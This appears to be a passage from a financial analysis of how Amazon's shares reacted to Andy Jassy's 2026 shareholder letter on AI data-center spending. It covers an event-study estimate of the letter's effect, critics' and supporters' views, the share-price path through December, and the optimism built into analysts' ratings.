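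Effect of the news = actual change – expected change

The simplest estimate of the expected change is the change in a market index. The Nasdaq composite rose 0.8 percent, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/9/2026* (2026). Subtracting that from Amazon's gain leaves 4.8 percentage points attributable to the letter. If Amazon's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index, a ratio chosen for illustration, the expected rise is 1.2 percent, leaving 4.4 points for the letter.

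Comparing Amazon with other companies that depend on AI spending gives lower figures:

| Compared with | Change on 9 April | Amazon's extra gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq composite | +0.8% | 4.8 points |
| Nvidia | +1.0% | 4.6 points |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | +2.1% | 3.5 points |
| Meta | +2.6% | 3.0 points |

The Meta comparison probably removes too much, since Meta announced its CoreWeave deal that day and part of its gain presumably came from that.

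Amazon also announced a $25 billion plan for data centers in Mississippi, and its pharmacy agreed to offer same-day delivery of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, according to Barchart's *Amazon (AMZN) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why*. An event study that uses one day's prices can't separate the effects of these announcements from the effect of the letter. Barchart also credits a drop in energy prices after the ceasefire with Iran, but American crude oil rose 3.7 percent on 9 April. Barchart's explanation fits the day before, when oil fell and the Nasdaq gained 2.8 percent, according to that day's *Stock Market Update*.

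The war also affected that day's trading. Stocks were slightly down for most of the morning because the ceasefire looked fragile, then turned upward shortly before midday on a report that Israel would open talks with Lebanon. Amazon was already up 1.5 percent before the market opened, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's annualized AI revenue exceeds $15 billion, CEO Jassy says* (2026), so the talks did not cause that early gain. The rest of the gain came as investors became more willing to take risks, though some of it may have come later because they needed time to read Jassy's 5,000-word letter.

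Amazon's shares were also rising before the letter came out. Malik (2026), in *AMZN Stock Turns Positive For 2026 On AWS Momentum*, reports that they rose more than 13 percent over four days, which means they had gained about 7 percent in the three days before the letter. The Nasdaq gained about 3.5 percent in those three days. Amazon was therefore already beating the index by more than a percentage point a day, and might have done so again on the fourth day without the letter.

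Allowing for all this, the letter probably added between 3 and 5 percent to Amazon's value, or roughly $70 billion to $120 billion. That is a large effect for a letter that mostly defended an existing plan. It shows that Jassy changed investors' expectations, but investors could still be wrong about the data centers.

### The case for the letter

Malik reports that the investment bank William Blair called the letter Jassy's most impactful so far because it gave the clearest defense of Amazon's strategy and added new evidence. The firm put Amazon on its list of highest-confidence picks.

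The main new evidence was AWS's AI revenue, which Amazon had never disclosed before. SiliconANGLE suggests the disclosure was one reason the shares rose. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, which holds Amazon shares, called the figure "a strong validation" of AWS's ability to turn the AI boom into revenue, according to a Reuters report that Internet Retailing reprinted as *Amazon CEO reveals AI revenue, dismisses spending doubts*. The same article notes that Microsoft's AI business had passed a $13 billion run rate in late 2024, more than a year before AWS reported $15 billion. The two companies may count AI revenue differently, but the comparison makes the figure look like weaker evidence that customers prefer AWS.

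Citron Research, an investment research firm, was more optimistic about the chips. It set a $300 target for the shares and described the chip business as "another trillion-dollar company hidden inside Amazon", according to TradingPedia's *Amazon flags strong AI chip revenue growth in letter* (2026). A value of $1 trillion would be 20 times the unit's hypothetical revenue of $50 billion and 50 times its actual run rate of $20 billion. That valuation would also count some value twice, because most of the benefit of cheap chips already appears in AWS's profits. Citron's target implies a smaller increase, since at $300 a share all of Amazon would be worth about $700 billion more than on the day of the letter.

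### The case against it

The Daily Upside's *In CapEx Manifesto, Amazon CEO Defends Billions in AI Investments* sums up Jassy's message as "What bubble?" and adds, "Of course, he has to say that." A chief executive who has just committed $200 billion would deny there was a bubble whether or not he believed it, so investors can learn very little from his denial. The objection is weaker against his figures, which would be much harder to invent.

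The same article says the shares had not fully recovered from their fall in February. That was true until the letter came out. The shares closed at $221.25 on 8 April, just below their price of about $222.70 before Amazon announced the plan. They rose above that price the next day.

GeekWire's *Not on a hunch* reads Jassy's letter as an implicit plea for patience. That request is reasonable, but shareholders also need to know how to tell when they have waited too long. Jassy gives them no target for returns and no date for when cash flow will recover.

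Thurrott compares AWS's quarterly AI revenue of about $3.75 billion with quarterly spending of about $50 billion. This overstates the gap because it treats Amazon's whole budget as AI spending and compares revenue from old data centers with the cost of new ones. Thurrott also calls AWS's AI business "far from profitable" without giving a figure. Amazon doesn't report AI profits separately, so that may be true, but AWS as a whole had a 38 percent operating margin that quarter.

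Thurrott's doubts about customer commitments are harder to dismiss because Jassy withheld the figure that could have resolved them. He said only "a substantial portion," which analysts can't put into a forecast or check against later results.

Other critics noticed what Jassy left out. His letter runs about ten pages and mentions "AWS" 46 times but gives advertising a single sentence, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's $69B ad business gets one sentence in Jassy's 2025 letter* (2026). Juozas Kaziukėnas, an analyst who follows Amazon's marketplace, found it "striking" that Jassy said so little about the independent merchants who sell most of the products on the site, as Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy's annual letter to shareholders didn't say* (2026) reported. Advertising and the marketplace help pay for the data centers, so an investor who doubts the AI plan would want to know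 how well they can support it, and advertising did become a problem in October.

Some of the coverage made Jassy's case sound stronger than it was. Halverson writes in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy defends spending $200 billion in AI push* that Amazon expects to recoup much of its spending in 2027 and 2028, but Jassy wrote only that AWS would start billing for much of the capacity in those years. SiliconANGLE's summary applies the customer commitments to the whole $200 billion, although Jassy was referring only to AWS's part. Parameter describes the hypothetical $50 billion of chip revenue as money Amazon could make from outside customers, when most of it would come from AWS. Investors who relied on such summaries may have bought the shares for reasons Jassy never gave.

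### From April to December

The shares rose to a record high after the letter, with setbacks along the way. The first came with the April results, when the shares fell nearly 2 percent in late trading even though AWS's sales grew 28 percent, the most in 15 quarters. Investors were worried about capital spending, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon's cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*. Byerly (2026) reported in *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Stock Price Down 3.5%* that the shares were trading at $237.47 on 17 June, which was only slightly higher than on the day of the letter.

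Amazon raised its spending plan by $20 billion at the end of July. Its shares were at about $248 in late October, a little above their mid-June price, so the larger plan did no obvious lasting damage to the share price.

On 29 October Amazon reported AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years, but the shares fell again in late trading, first by 5 percent and then by more than 7. This time investors had several reasons to sell. Herrera reports that revenue and profit fell short of expectations, advertising grew by a disappointing 12 percent, and Amazon's profit forecast for the holiday quarter was below analysts' predictions. Free cash flow was also deeply negative, and Amazon warned that capex would rise again in 2027. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to AI spending, though shareholders presumably tolerate it less when the businesses that fund it are slowing.

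The shares rebounded the following Monday, 2 November, when they were up 4.4 percent at about $250.80, according to 每日经济新闻's *亚马逊股价上涨4.4%，报250.795美元/股，总市值报2.71万亿美元* (2026). Oil prices fell 7 percent that day, so the rebound may have had as much to do with the wider economy as with Amazon.

Three days later, AI shares fell sharply. Amazon dropped from $271.68 at the start of trading to $256.61, losing about $155 billion in market value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Amazon Drops 5.5%, Erasing Around $155 Billion in One Session* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 lost 4.8 percent that day, so most of Amazon's fall was part of a wider market decline. By midday on 10 November the shares were back at $270.87, Byerly (2026) reported in *Amazon.com (NASDAQ:AMZN) Shares Climb 1.5%*.

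Amazon was the best-performing stock in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, in November, while Nvidia lost 25 percent. *Amazon Won November Among the Magnificent 7 Stocks. Nvidia Lost 25%* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests that investors now distinguish between companies that can prove their AI spending pays and those that can't. That may partly explain the difference, but Amazon also buys the equipment that Nvidia sells. If investors expected the large cloud companies to spend less, they would sell Nvidia and might well buy Amazon, whose free cash flow would improve. Amazon's performance is therefore not clear evidence that investors had come to approve of its spending plan.

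| Date in 2026 | Share price | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | about $222.70 | Last close before the plan |
| 6 February | $210.32 | Close after the plan |
| 9 April | $233.65 | Close on the day of the letter |
| 17 June | $237.47 | During trading |
| 30 October | about $240 | Close after the third-quarter results |
| 10 November | $270.87 | During trading |
| 2 December | about $262.50 | Close |

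On the morning of 3 December, Amazon's shares slipped to $258.71 before the market opened, according to AktienCheck's *Cloud-Riese unter Druck* (2026), which lists doubts about AI spending among the reasons. At the previous day's close, they were 18 percent higher than before Amazon announced the plan. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 9 percent over roughly the same period.

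### Why analysts kept recommending the shares

Analysts' recommendations barely changed during the year:

| | Buy or equivalent | Average target | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 66 of 70 analysts | – | $210.32 |
| April | 64 of 68 | $281.27 | $233.65 |
| November | 59 of 61 | $326.51 | $252.07 |

The November figures come from *Amazon Has 59 Buy Ratings and Not a Single Sell* (Jadeja, 2026). The shares were then 12 percent below their 52-week high of $287.20 and had fallen 2 percent in a week. Services count different analysts, so small changes in these totals mean little.

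Analysts and traders differed partly because they were judging different things. A price target is usually a forecast for a year ahead, so if an analyst's forecast hasn't changed, a fall in the price makes the share more attractive. A target of $326.51 implied a gain of 14 percent when Amazon's shares were at their high and 30 percent when they were at $252.07. Many ratings are also relative. "Overweight" means that an investor should hold more of a share than its weight in an index, which can be good advice even when the price falls, as long as other shares fall further.

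But ratings also lean toward optimism. Analysts want access to the executives of the companies they cover, and a sell rating can make that access harder to get. Many work for banks that earn fees from companies' bond sales, which creates another incentive for optimism, and Amazon borrowed about $98 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Banks have to keep their analysts separate from that business, and there is no evidence that it influenced any of Amazon's ratings. An analyst who dislikes a company may also stop covering it, which removes a low rating from the average.

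When D.A. Davidson downgraded Amazon in February, it rated the shares "Neutral" rather than "Sell", although its new target of $175 was 17 percent below the next closing price. An investor who looked only at ratings would have missed that the firm was forecasting a large loss. Even the downside target in Jadeja's article, $275.66, was 9 percent above the market price at the time. The model behind it gives analysts' average target a weight of 60 percent, so the result builds in their optimism without testing it.

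Almost every analyst gives Amazon the same rating in good months and bad, so the rating contains very little information. Their price targets and reasoning are more useful, and much of the reasoning depends on cash flow. In February, UBS's target of $301 was 21.5 times the roughly $14 a share it expected Amazon to earn in 2027. At a share price of $252.07, investors were paying only 18 times those earnings, perhaps because they doubted the forecast or wanted a discount for profits that Amazon was spending on data centers before shareholders saw any cash.

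Doubt about timing alone could explain a gap this large. Suppose an analyst and an investor agree on how much cash Amazon will ever produce, but the investor expects each dollar to arrive two years later. If both want a return of 8 percent a year, the shares are worth 14 percent less to the investor (1 ÷ 1.08² is about 0.86). An analyst who expects free cash flow to recover in 2027 can therefore call the shares cheap at a price that seems fair to an investor who expects the recovery in 2029.
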